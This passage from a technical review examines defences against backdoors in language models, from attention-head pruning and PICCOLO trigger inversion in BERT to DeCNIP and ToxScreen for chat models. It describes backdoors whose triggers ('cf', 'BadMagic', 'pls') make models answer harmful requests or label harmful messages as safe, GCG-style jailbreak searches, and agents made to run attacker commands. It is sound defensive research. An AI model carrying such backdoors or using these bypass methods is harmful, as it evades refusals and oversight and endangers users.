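| BadNets, other data | 8.27% | 83.18% | 38.46% | 34.91% | 9.72% | 9.53% |
| BadNets, same data | 8.27% | 100% | 99.06% | 46.45% | 14.25% | 14.63% |
| Layer-wise, other data | 8.27% | 98.27% | 85.96% | 21.07% | 83.55% | 14.57% |
| Layer-wise, same data | 8.27% | 100% | 100% | 97.76% | 100% | 71.07% |
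| Syntactic, same data | 25.47% | 41.73% | 33.35% | 35.56% | 40.05% | 34.53% |
| Style, same data | 17.80% | 35.37% | 28.22% | 27.43% | 34.02% | 29.53% |

PURE almost eliminated the BadNets backdoors, but the penalty alone worked equally well. Pruning alone was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs in the first row. Pruning contributed more against the layer-wise attack, where combining it with the penalty worked better than using either alone. When the layer-wise attacker had the user's own data, the backdoor still worked on 71% of reviews after PURE.

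The syntactic and style results need to be compared with the error rates of clean models, because rewriting a review can obscure its meaning. Even a BERT without a backdoor mislabelled a quarter of the negative reviews after syntactic rewriting. Applying PURE to a clean BERT raised the error rate to 30.28% for syntax and 23.22% for style. After PURE, the backdoored models' error rates were only four to six percentage points higher than those of clean models treated the same way.

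### Six ways to choose the heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six rules for pruning attention heads, none of which uses the trigger. They tested the rules on SST-2 against the syntactic and style attacks, and fine-tuned the models on clean data.

| Rule | Heads it removes | Flip rate, syntactic | Flip rate, style |
|---|---|---|---|
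| Gradient | Those whose key weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean text | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Gradient with sparsification | The same, with a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning | 33.62% | 31.56% |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually the one with the lowest variance, sometimes a random one | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Layer-wise | Those with the lowest variance, from 20% in early layers to 80% in late ones | 37.35% | 33.01% |
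| Bayesian | Those whose uncertainty is lowest when random parts of the model are off | 37.37% | 29.52% |
| Random ensemble | Random ones, in several copies of the model | 37.54% | 32.31% |

A head's key weights help determine which tokens it attends to. The gradient rule seems reasonable because fine-tuning would probably leave a backdoor intact in the heads that the rule removes, as it does in dormant neurons.

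Plain fine-tuning left flip rates of 41.73% for the syntactic attack and 35.37% for the style attack. The best pruning rules left rates about ten and seven points lower, but raising the learning rate without removing any heads also lowered them, to 33.35% and 28.22%. Only the gradient rule did better than this against the syntactic attack, and only reinforcement learning did better against the style attack, by 0.11 points. Removing heads at random achieved about 40% of the best rule's improvement in both cases, although averaging several models may have improved its results.

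Much of the gain may therefore come from retraining rather than from finding the right heads. Every pruned model was also fine-tuned, and removing heads forces the remaining ones to change more. A better test would remove the same number of random heads from a single model and retrain it the same way. The experiments also don't show that the pruned heads carried the backdoor.

The differences between the rules are too small to rank them with confidence. The average results for all four comparison methods, including plain fine-tuning and PURE, are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published, so Chapagain and colleagues probably did not rerun these methods. The two papers also describe different test sets, one with 872 sentences and the other with 6,730.

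Retraining doesn't fully explain PURE's results. When the attacker had the user's data, the BadNets backdoor still worked on 99% of reviews after retraining with a higher learning rate, but on only about 15% after PURE. Most of that improvement came from the attention penalty, which doesn't require the defender to identify any particular attention head.

### PICCOLO makes words adjustable

In 2022, Liu, Shen and colleagues presented *PICCOLO*, a scanner for backdoored text models. In *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu treats PICCOLO and ABS as parts of the same line of research.

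Trigger inversion needs gradients with respect to the input. A defender can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly more like another one. The model looks up each token's vector in a table, so there is no gradient with respect to the token itself.

A search for the trigger can adjust word vectors directly, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any word. In a model whose trigger was "immensity", such a search found a vector that flipped the classification of all 20 test sentences. The nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. Searching over tokens also failed. The trigger consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", but the search returned "im", "van" and "duty".

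In PICCOLO, the defender describes an unknown trigger word by a list of weights, one for each of about 7,000 common words. Two matrix multiplications turn the list into vectors:

e = x · M₁ · M₂

Here x is the list of weights, M₁ converts words into tokens, and M₂ converts tokens into vectors. If x is 1 for a known word and 0 for all the others, the result is the same as in the original lookup. Intermediate weights give a mixture of the words' vectors. Suppose three one-token words have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). With the weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the model receives (0.1, 1.4). Gradients then show which weight to increase. All the tokens of a longer word change together, so the search cannot combine "im" with "duty".

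The defender inserts two such unknown words into clean sentences and adjusts their weights to make the model output a chosen label. They repeat this for every label and keep the words with the highest weights. If any of these words, or any pair of them, flips more than 90% of the sentences, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor.

### Stimulating the sentence vector

This check often misses long triggers. One model's trigger had seven words, and no single word or pair of them flipped the classification of enough sentences. Three of them together did ("discern", "belief" and "commentator"), but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the search. Liu and colleagues therefore added a test of whether the model is unusually sensitive to a word, even if the word alone doesn't activate the backdoor.

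For each suspected word, the defender trains a linear classifier to predict from BERT's final classification vector whether a sentence contains the word. The classifier's weights θ show how BERT represents the word's presence. In a test with 500 random words, such classifiers were over 90% accurate on average.

The defender then measures how much each coordinate of that vector matters to the label. They draw random vectors, change one coordinate at a time while keeping the others fixed, and record the score of the target label minus that of the original label. This is the ABS stimulation test applied to the coordinates of the final vector instead of neurons inside the network. The importance I of coordinate i is

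I(i) = average of (largest score difference − smallest score difference)

The word's total score is

d = Σ θ(i)·I(i)

With the importance values 5, 1 and 1, for example, a word with weights 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 scores 4.4, while one with weights 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 1.7. A high score means the label depends mainly on the coordinates that reveal the word. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the highest-scoring word in a clean model scored 119. The defender flags a model if any word scores above 170.

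I(i) is never negative, so it shows how strongly a coordinate affects the label but not in which direction. The threshold comes from experience with particular models, so a defender with another kind of classifier may need a different one.

Like ABS, PICCOLO changes one value while holding the rest fixed, and it treats a reconstructed trigger as evidence of a backdoor. But the defender stimulates only the transformer's output, which avoids most of the difficulties with polysemantic neurons and compensating layers. The backdoor also doesn't have to depend on a single coordinate of that output, because the score adds up all of them. The defender learns that the model probably has a backdoor and which words may activate it but, unlike with ABS, not which neurons to remove.

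In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) later focused on improving the search for trigger words.

### Results in the TrojAI text rounds

Rounds 5 to 7 of the TrojAI competition used text models. In rounds 5 and 6, the models judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and in round 7 they labelled the names of people, places and other entities. The table compares PICCOLO with GBDA, a token-search method that Liu and colleagues adapted to find backdoors. All results are for the organisers' test sets.

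| Round | Backdoored models found, PICCOLO | Clean models flagged, PICCOLO | Backdoored models found, GBDA | Clean models flagged, GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 of 254 | 11 of 215 | 173 | 41 |
| 6 | 213 of 240 | 18 of 240 | 165 | 70 |
| 7 | 159 of 192 | 6 of 192 | Not tested | Not tested |

PICCOLO flagged 3% to 8% of the clean models. It ranked first in rounds 6 and 7, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92. Another team won round 5, where many triggers appeared in both the training and test models, so teams could train a classifier to recognise them. PICCOLO's entry for that round also included a trained classifier.

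Without the sensitivity test, PICCOLO missed 95 of the 240 backdoored models in round 6 instead of 27, and flagged only two fewer clean models. This is good evidence that stimulation can help detect backdoors in transformers, although the test also depends on the linear classifiers, and Liu and colleagues did not measure the two contributions separately.

Triggers that were long, natural phrases remained difficult to detect. Across the training and test models of round 5, PICCOLO detected 96% of backdoors triggered by a single character but only 68% of those triggered by phrases or sentences. It missed most of the 19 models that had the same long sentence as their trigger.

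PICCOLO detected the syntactic attack, which head pruning had only weakened, in 18 of 20 backdoored BERT models trained on SST-2. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. Its search could find words that stood in for the sentence structure because the attack's rewritten sentences reuse the same openings. For example, "when you" appeared 120 times in the poisoned training data but only three times in the clean data.

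An attacker who knows the word list can choose a trigger outside it. In that case PICCOLO detected 53% to 58% of the models, compared with 83% to 87% when Liu and colleagues used a larger list that included the trigger words. Attackers who trained their models to lower the sensitivity score mostly failed, because the backdoor weakened before it escaped detection.

### Stimulating BERT's MLP neurons

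No published study seems to have applied the original ABS stimulation test to BERT's MLP neurons. Liu and colleagues list ABS among the image scanners that don't apply to text, and note that most such methods need continuous inputs. In ABS, however, only the trigger reconstruction needs continuous inputs. The stimulation step changes activations inside the network, which are continuous in BERT too.

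The cost would be manageable. PICCOLO's defender has 20 clean sentences per label, or 40 for a classifier with two labels. Testing every MLP neuron at 20 activation levels would take

36,864 × 40 × 20 = 29,491,200 partial passes

At the 1,000 passes per second assumed earlier for a much larger model, this would take about eight hours.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem. In a classifier with only two labels, stimulating an ordinary neuron that responds to praise might raise the score for "positive" on every negative review. The gap that ABS uses to rank neurons would then no longer distinguish that neuron from a backdoor neuron, so it would be better to try the method on a classifier that sorts news into several topics.

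## Pruning backdoors out of generative language models

Two studies published in July 2026 tried to prune backdoors out of chat models, with very different results. DeCNIP, by Li and colleagues (not the team behind RNP), weakens about one neuron in a thousand and almost eliminated the backdoors they tested. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues removed up to 90% of a model's components and found that one type of backdoor weakened no faster than the model's general ability.

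### Searching for a string that ends refusals

DeCNIP is designed for backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Li and colleagues used four such attacks. Two plant the backdoor by training on poisoned examples, with the triggers "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". The other two edit the model's weights directly, with the triggers "BadMagic" and "cf".

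The method is based on an observation about activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first layer, the activations for a harmful request were similar with and without the trigger. By layer 31, the activations for harmful requests with the trigger were more similar to those for harmless requests than to those for the same kind of harmful request without the trigger. The researchers concluded that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

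A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore search for a string m that has the same effect:

min over m of Σ CrossEntropy(model(m + x), model(y))

Here x is a harmful request and y is a harmless one. The cross-entropy is lower the more closely the model's output distributions for the two requests agree. For example, suppose replies can begin only with "Here" or "Sorry", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on harmless requests. If a string changes the probabilities on a harmful request to 0.2 and 0.8, the cross-entropy is 1.47. If another string changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the cross-entropy is 0.44, so the defender prefers the second string.

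The search starts with a string of three exclamation marks. At each step, the defender uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries a batch of strings that each differ from the current one by a single token, and keeps the best. If the new string makes the model comply with enough harmful requests, the defender adds it to a set of suspected triggers. Li and colleagues adapted this procedure from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search for jailbreaks, which are strings that make a chat model comply whether or not it has a backdoor.

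### From the string to the neurons

The defender next compares activations. For every unit in every MLP, they calculate the average activation on harmless requests, on harmful requests, and on harmful requests that contain one of the suspected triggers. The average of the first two values is the baseline N, and the third value is T. A unit is suspect if it meets either of these rules:

Over-activation: N > 0, T > 0, T − N > η and (T − N)/N > λ

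Sign change: N·T < 0 and |T − N| > η

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the difference threshold η is 1 and the ratio threshold λ is 0.25. Four invented neurons show how the rules work.

| Baseline N | With trigger T | Difference | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Flagged for over-activation |
| 6.0 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | Not flagged |
| −0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | – | Flagged for a sign change |
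| 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.67 | Not flagged |

The last neuron changes as much as the first, but in the opposite direction, and neither rule covers a neuron whose activation falls but stays above zero. The fine-pruning paper had warned that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that are normally active, and DeCNIP would miss many of these neurons.

The gated MLP described earlier has three weight matrices. The defender applies the rules to each, but uses only the over-activation rule for the gate. This rule does not flag a gate that is closed on ordinary text and opens for the trigger, because its baseline is negative. Such a gate is the closest equivalent to the dormant neurons that fine-pruning targets, and the defender can find it only through the other two matrices. For the last matrix, the "neurons" seem to be coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, rather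 than the usual MLP neurons.

The baseline causes another problem. Li and colleagues define a backdoor critical neuron as one whose activation on triggered requests differs clearly from its activation on both harmful and harmless requests, but the rules compare T only with the average of the two. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 on harmless requests and 0.2 on harmful ones, so N is 1.6. If the trigger makes a harmful request look harmless, the neuron's activation rises to 3.0. The difference is 1.4 and the ratio is 0.875, so the defender flags the neuron even though it is behaving exactly as it does on a harmless request. It may be part of how the model normally determines whether to comply.

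The defender multiplies the flagged units' weights by a damping factor α instead of setting the units to zero. Across five models and four attacks, the researchers damped between 0.04% and 0.13% of the units. They chose η and λ separately for each model to keep this share in what they considered a reasonable range, so the percentages don't measure how many neurons a backdoor occupies.

### How far attack success fell

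Li and colleagues used 50 harmful and 100 harmless requests to find and damp the neurons, then tested the models on 712 other harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if one classifier judged the reply unsafe and another confirmed that it followed the harmful instruction. This is stricter than counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The table gives the average success rate over the four attacks.

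| Model | No defence | Weight pruning | Fine-tuning | DeCNIP, found strings | DeCNIP, planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.36% | 20.93% | 54.06% | 9.39% | 10.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.08% | 37.02% | 52.67% | 0.26% | 0.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.01% | 25.56% | 2.05% | 4.43% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.92% | 32.50% | 1.22% | 0.39% | 1.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 33.27% | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.24% |
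| Mean | 65.18% | 29.86% | 22.61% | 2.90% | 2.52% |

The 2.90% mean is slightly too low, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The results for individual attacks on Qwen3-8B average 2.08%, not 0.01%, and recalculating the overall mean from all the individual results gives about 3.4%. On the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, DeCNIP reduced the average success rate from 56.53% to 7.33%.

Weight pruning is a general method for making language models smaller, and it takes no account of backdoors. The fine-tuning baseline trains the model on published examples of safe behaviour. It did nearly as well as DeCNIP on Gemma and both Qwen models, but it severely damaged Qwen2.5. The share of programming problems that Qwen2.5 solved at the first attempt fell from 74.76% to 0.43%, compared with 73.36% after DeCNIP. A model that can no longer follow instructions will also fail to follow harmful ones, so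 its low attack success rate does not show that fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Fine-tuning did much less damage to Qwen3-8B, which solved 80.80% of the problems originally, 73.20% after fine-tuning and 79.16% after DeCNIP.

The two defences designed for BERT, PURE and the gradient rule for removing attention heads, transferred badly to generative models. They left average attack success rates of 31.83% and 31.09%, respectively. On Llama-3.1, they reduced the share of programming problems solved from 48.99% to 0.61% and 12.40%, respectively.

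DeCNIP kept about 97% of the models' performance on average over three benchmarks. The largest losses were on MT-Bench, where another language model grades conversations out of ten. Qwen2.5's score fell from 8.23 to 7.41 and Llama-3.1's from 7.89 to 7.24. DeCNIP defended Llama-2-7B-Chat least well: the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor still worked on 16.25% of requests and the "cf" backdoor on 15.97%.

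Li and colleagues also wanted the repaired model to keep refusing harmful requests that contain no trigger, but they report no success rates for such requests before or after the repair. Training a model to answer harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general, so without these rates it is unclear how much of the original 65.18% depended on the triggers.

### The damped neurons have other jobs

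The paper gives two default values for the damping factor α, 0.01 in the list of settings for all five models and 0.1 in the experiments on α. The choice matters a great deal, as these results for the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor show. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of programming problems solved.

| Damping factor α | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
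| 0 (full removal) | 0.14% / 0.49% | 0.42% / 0.85% | 4.17% / 1.59% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% / 4.51% | 2.36% / 1.34% | 4.72% / 12.68% |
| 0.1 | 0.97% / 47.92% | 4.72% / 79.34% | 4.75% / 57.36% |
| 0.25 | 1.81% / 48.52% | 41.67% / 79.51% | 8.61% / 59.05% |
| 0.5 | 15.28% / 48.76% | 68.47% / 80.24% | 15.00% / 59.17% |
| 1 (no change) | 86.53% / 48.90% | 78.47% / 80.98% | 26.53% / 60.37% |

The main results match those for 0.1, so Li and colleagues must have used that value. A defender who followed the list of settings would have removed the backdoor along with nearly all of the Llama and Qwen models' programming ability.

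In the first row, removing the flagged units, about 0.1% of the total, almost eliminated all three models' ability to program. This is strong evidence against the idea that a backdoor has neurons of its own, because removing units that served only the backdoor would leave the model's other abilities unchanged. The flagged units may include some of the outlier coordinates that clean transformers also have, since η is an absolute threshold and units with very large activations can exceed it more easily.

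Damping works because a partial reduction harms the backdoor more than the model's ordinary abilities. At a tenth of their original strength, the units still support programming but not the backdoor. Li and colleagues do not explain why. The usable range can be narrow. On Qwen3-8B, raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 increased attack success from 4.72% to 41.67%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could still find a good value by lowering α until the model's ordinary performance starts to drop, then using the last value before the drop.

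### Hundreds of models with clean controls

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test whether a defender can find a planted trigger under realistic conditions. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and does not know whether a backdoor exists.

The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The simplest trigger is the word "pls". Others are a sentence that gives the year as 2027, a set of phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and a request written in Gen-Z slang. For every combination of settings, the researchers also trained a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

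The backdoors have four objectives. The first is to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, as in the DeCNIP experiments. The second is to make a model that screens messages label harmful ones as safe. The third, sentiment steering, is to make every reply extremely negative. The fourth, entity steering, is to make the model negative about one person, and any prompt about him triggers it.

This table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each objective and model, followed by the rate for the same model without the trigger.

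| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusals | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Label harmful as safe | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
| Sentiment steering | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| Entity steering | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

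The attacks vary more than the researchers' description of them as high-quality implies. Sentiment steering barely worked on the 7B and 70B models. The 12B model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for only part of its 79% compliance rate. The DeCNIP results don't include a comparison without the trigger.

### Planted triggers and ordinary jailbreaks

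The most successful method of finding triggers in ToxScreen was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

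This test is easier than the task a defender would face in practice. The researchers knew that the planted trigger was among the candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender who tried only single tokens would not test the full phrase "the year is 2027", and trying every ordered pair from 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates.

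However, part of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. In a preliminary experiment by Li and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full phrase "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests and the single word "OpenAI" on 64%. But "Bad" worked on only 34% of requests, compared with 70% for "BadMagic", and on Qwen2.5 the fragment "gic" worked on 6%. These differences are too large to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form.

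In some ToxScreen models, almost any string worked as a trigger. For the 8B model trained to stop refusing, candidates other than the planted trigger had a median success rate of 53%. On the 4B model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random candidates produced the wrong label, so ranking first did not set the planted trigger apart. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model this vulnerable as suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.

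They also tried three gradient-based searches. In the GCG test, they looked for a five-token ending that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". None of the three methods found a planted trigger, and all converged on generic jailbreak strings instead.

This result casts doubt on the claim that DeCNIP detects backdoors, because DeCNIP uses the same kind of search. Its search also found strings unrelated to the planted triggers, such as "Hawth grpc!" for a Llama-3.1 model whose trigger was "BadMagic". Li and colleagues treat these strings as triggers that reveal the backdoor, because their average success rates were close to those of the planted triggers. But they kept a string only if it reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, so similar rates were almost guaranteed. Some of the strings are also near-duplicates, such as "Hawth grpc!" and "! grpc!" for the same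 model, which is unsurprising because the search changes one token at a time.

The search objective rewards any string that makes the model answer a harmful request instead of refusing it, whether that string is a backdoor trigger or a generic jailbreak. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes the two. An adversary plants a backdoor deliberately, while most of the jailbreak strings that such searches find are by-products of ordinary training.

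The experiments don't show that DeCNIP can tell whether a model has a backdoor. Li and colleagues don't report running the search on clean models, so DeCNIP's false alarm rate is unknown. If the search found equally effective strings for clean models, finding one would not be evidence of a backdoor. DeCNIP's acceptance threshold also depends on the success rate of the planted trigger, which a real defender doesn't know and which doesn't exist for a clean model.

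The repair may still work. After damping, the planted triggers succeeded on only 2.52% of requests, slightly less often than the strings the search had found. If the defender selected the neurons using only the found strings, those strings and the planted triggers must depend on some of the same neurons. The search may have found another way to activate the backdoor. Alternatively, any successful jailbreak may have to disable the model's refusals, and damping the neurons involved may make refusals harder to disable by any means. In that case, DeCNIP would protect against jailbreaks in general and should also protect clean models.

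### Telling triggers from jailbreaks by the weights

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. They start with the refusal direction, an axis in the residual stream that shows how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. Let B be the position of the model's activations along this axis. B depends on the input x and on the weights θ, and the researchers calculate the mixed second derivative

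M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This matrix shows how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on B. Its spectral norm σ₁, the measure that CLP applies to channels, shows how strong this effect can be. For each candidate string c, the researchers compare σ₁ with its value when no string is present:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the string / σ₁ without the string

A simplified model with one weight and one input shows why this might help. Suppose B = s·θ·x, where s is the share of the computation that still passes through the refusal mechanism. The mixed derivative is then s. A jailbreak and a trigger can both stop the refusal by lowering B. A jailbreak that makes the request look less harmful lowers x but leaves s at 1, so ρ stays at 1. A trigger that bypasses 80% of the mechanism lowers s to 0.2, so ρ falls to 0.2.

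When the researchers kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.8, they excluded most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But their comparison shows only one averaged point per model size for the planted triggers, and their method description gives the ρ limit as 0.7, not 0.8. A test on new models with a fixed limit would be more convincing.

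The method also showed that a backdoor can spread to related phrases. In an 8B model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. All these names greatly reduced σ₁. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general, which gives a defender more chances to find the backdoor.

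Ordinary benchmarks also gave some evidence of the backdoors. The backdoored models' average accuracy over four tests stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean controls, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points. They fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in those with steered sentiment. Hughes and colleagues could see these differences because they had the controls, but a defender without a clean version of the model would not know what score to expect.

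### Pruning without knowing the trigger

In a separate experiment, Hughes and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a backdoor occupies a small part of a model while general ability is spread throughout it. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor first.

They compared five methods: removing attention heads, removing MLP layers, setting the smallest weights in the whole model to zero, setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero, and setting random weights to zero. They tested each at pruning levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 0.25.

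| Parts removed | Success, stopping refusals | Success, sentiment steering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 21% | 46% | About 0.58 |
| 50% of attention heads | About 10% | About 26% | 0.43–0.45 |
| 50% of MLP layers | About 7% | About 26% | 0.43–0.45 |
| 50% of weights in the whole model | About 2% | Not given | About 0.30 |
| 90% | Not given | 61–81% | 0.24 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for backdoors that stop refusals, because attack success fell by half or more while the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. It fails for sentiment steering, because the backdoor weakened no faster than the models' general ability.

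The 75% overstates how much ability was left, since a model that only guesses would still get over 40% of the original score. Measured from the guessing level, the models kept about (0.44 − 0.25)/(0.58 − 0.25) = 58% of their ability. The refusal backdoors kept between 33% and 48% of their success rate, so they still lost more than general ability did, but the gap is smaller than the 75% suggests. The sentiment backdoor kept 57%, almost the same as general ability.

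The starting rate of 21% is also low, because it is an average over models in which the backdoor often worked poorly. Some models complied with many harmful requests without the trigger, so part of the 21% may not be due to the backdoor. A damaged model is less able to write instructions that a classifier would label harmful, which lowers the success rate even if the trigger still stops the model from refusing.

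For sentiment steering, damage from pruning could instead raise the measured success rate. At 90% pruning, MMLU accuracy was at the guessing level, while sentiment success rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. But a language model classifies whether each reply is strongly negative, and it may misclassify the output of a model that can barely write. Testing the pruned models without the trigger would show whether the backdoor still caused those replies, but the researchers give no such figures.

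### Why the results differ

DeCNIP disabled backdoors by changing about 0.1% of the units, while Hughes and colleagues removed half of a model's heads or layers and still left part of each backdoor working. The main reason is probably how the researchers chose what to remove. In DeCNIP, the defender has a string that produces the unwanted behaviour and can compare activations with and without it. None of the five methods in ToxScreen uses activations. They remove large parts of the model, or weights that are small or random, so the results don't show whether choosing neurons more carefully would work. There was a similar difference between Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning in image classifiers, where having an estimate of the trigger greatly reduced the number of neurons to prune.

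DeCNIP's success doesn't show that it would work on sentiment steering, because Li and colleagues tested it only on attacks that stop refusals. This type was also easier to prune in ToxScreen. A chat model already has the knowledge to answer many harmful requests, so the backdoor only has to disable the refusal. A sentiment-steering backdoor that makes every reply extremely negative has to influence the choice of words throughout the reply, which may involve many more neurons.

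DeCNIP would also need changes before anyone could try this. It searches for strings that make harmful requests resemble harmless ones, which has nothing to do with tone. A defender could instead search for strings that cause negative replies, but Hughes and colleagues tried a gradient search with that aim and it did not recover the planted triggers. It is unknown whether the strings it found would lead to the right neurons. Since Hughes and colleagues have released their models, including the clean controls, other researchers could run DeCNIP on them and measure its false alarms and its effect on other kinds of backdoor.

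### Shared neurons in other studies

Other recent work also suggests that a backdoor in a language model often relies on parts the model needs for something else. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose trigger makes them switch languages. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two groups shared three to six heads, or 18% to 43% of all the distinct heads in the two groups combined. A defender who removed the trigger heads would therefore also remove part of the model's normal control over language.

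*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports a similar conflict involving refusals. The backdoor's direction in activation space correlated with the directions that control refusals, and deleting the backdoor direction made the model less safe.

A unit that responds to the trigger may not control the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features extracted from the MLPs and attention heads identified prompts with a trigger almost perfectly, but removing these features rarely stopped the model from switching languages. DeCNIP selects units by how strongly they respond, so it may damp some units unnecessarily. Damping the same number of randomly chosen units with similarly large activations would show how much the selection contributes.

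In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) merge the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model trained on a small dataset. They argue that the link between trigger and response is often spread over several layers. Merging dilutes the backdoor wherever it is, so the defender doesn't have to choose which neurons to prune. They also add relevant, harmless information to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. They report reductions in attack success of up to 98%.

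### Pruning as a baseline

Results for "pruning" in language models are hard to compare because researchers use the word for very different procedures. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the backdoor is in a LoRA adapter, a set of small trained matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The pruning baseline sets the smallest half of the adapter's weights to zero, or about 0.15% of all the model's parameters. It selects these weights without using neuron activations, so a poor result would be little evidence about whether backdoor neurons exist.

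*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) stays closer to the original methods, applying fine-pruning, ANP and CLP to the adapter of a model that writes text about pictures. For fine-pruning, the researchers remove up to 95% of the adapter's neurons, as long as the model's score falls by no more than 2.5%, and then fine-tune on 1,000 clean examples. Limiting the drop in score keeps the original stopping rule, but the defender has to know that the backdoor is in the adapter.

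They also had to choose new settings for the other two methods. They set CLP's threshold at one standard deviation above the mean, though its designers had recommended three to four for image classifiers. By the formula given earlier, the lower threshold could remove up to half of a layer's channels, while the recommended range would remove less than a tenth.

### A backdoor in dormant neurons

Language models can also contain backdoors that match the original hypothesis almost perfectly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker with access to the weights can confine a backdoor to fewer than ten dormant neurons, which are neurons whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. The attacker can then use the backdoor to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

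Such neurons are natural candidates for fine-pruning, but Zeng and colleagues point out that their dormancy does not prove that a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. A large model also has many other dormant neurons.

Examining the weights directly was more promising. AI agents built a detector that didn't need a clean version of the model for comparison. It recognised 91.4% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. That false alarm rate would be a problem when screening a public collection of models. If one model in 100 had such a backdoor, only about one in 12 flagged models would be backdoored.

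Zeng and colleagues also note that stimulation methods such as ABS assume a fixed target class, whereas their backdoor produces an action that spans several tokens and depends on the context. None of the studies of generative models described here tested stimulation of individual neurons, so there is no direct evidence of whether it can reveal a backdoor in a chat model.

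## Looking for the backdoor in heads, directions and learned features

Besides neurons, researchers can stimulate or remove whole MLPs, attention heads, directions in the residual stream, and features that a second network learns from a model's activations. If the neurons that carry a backdoor also serve other functions, one of these units may separate the backdoor more cleanly from the rest of the model.

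### Replacing whole modules

Researchers who study larger units mostly use ablation and activation patching. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average, much as a defender prunes a neuron. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy the component's output from one run into the other. Copying from a triggered run into a clean one is a form of stimulation. The trigger itself produces the copied value, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how far to raise the activation, but must already have the trigger.

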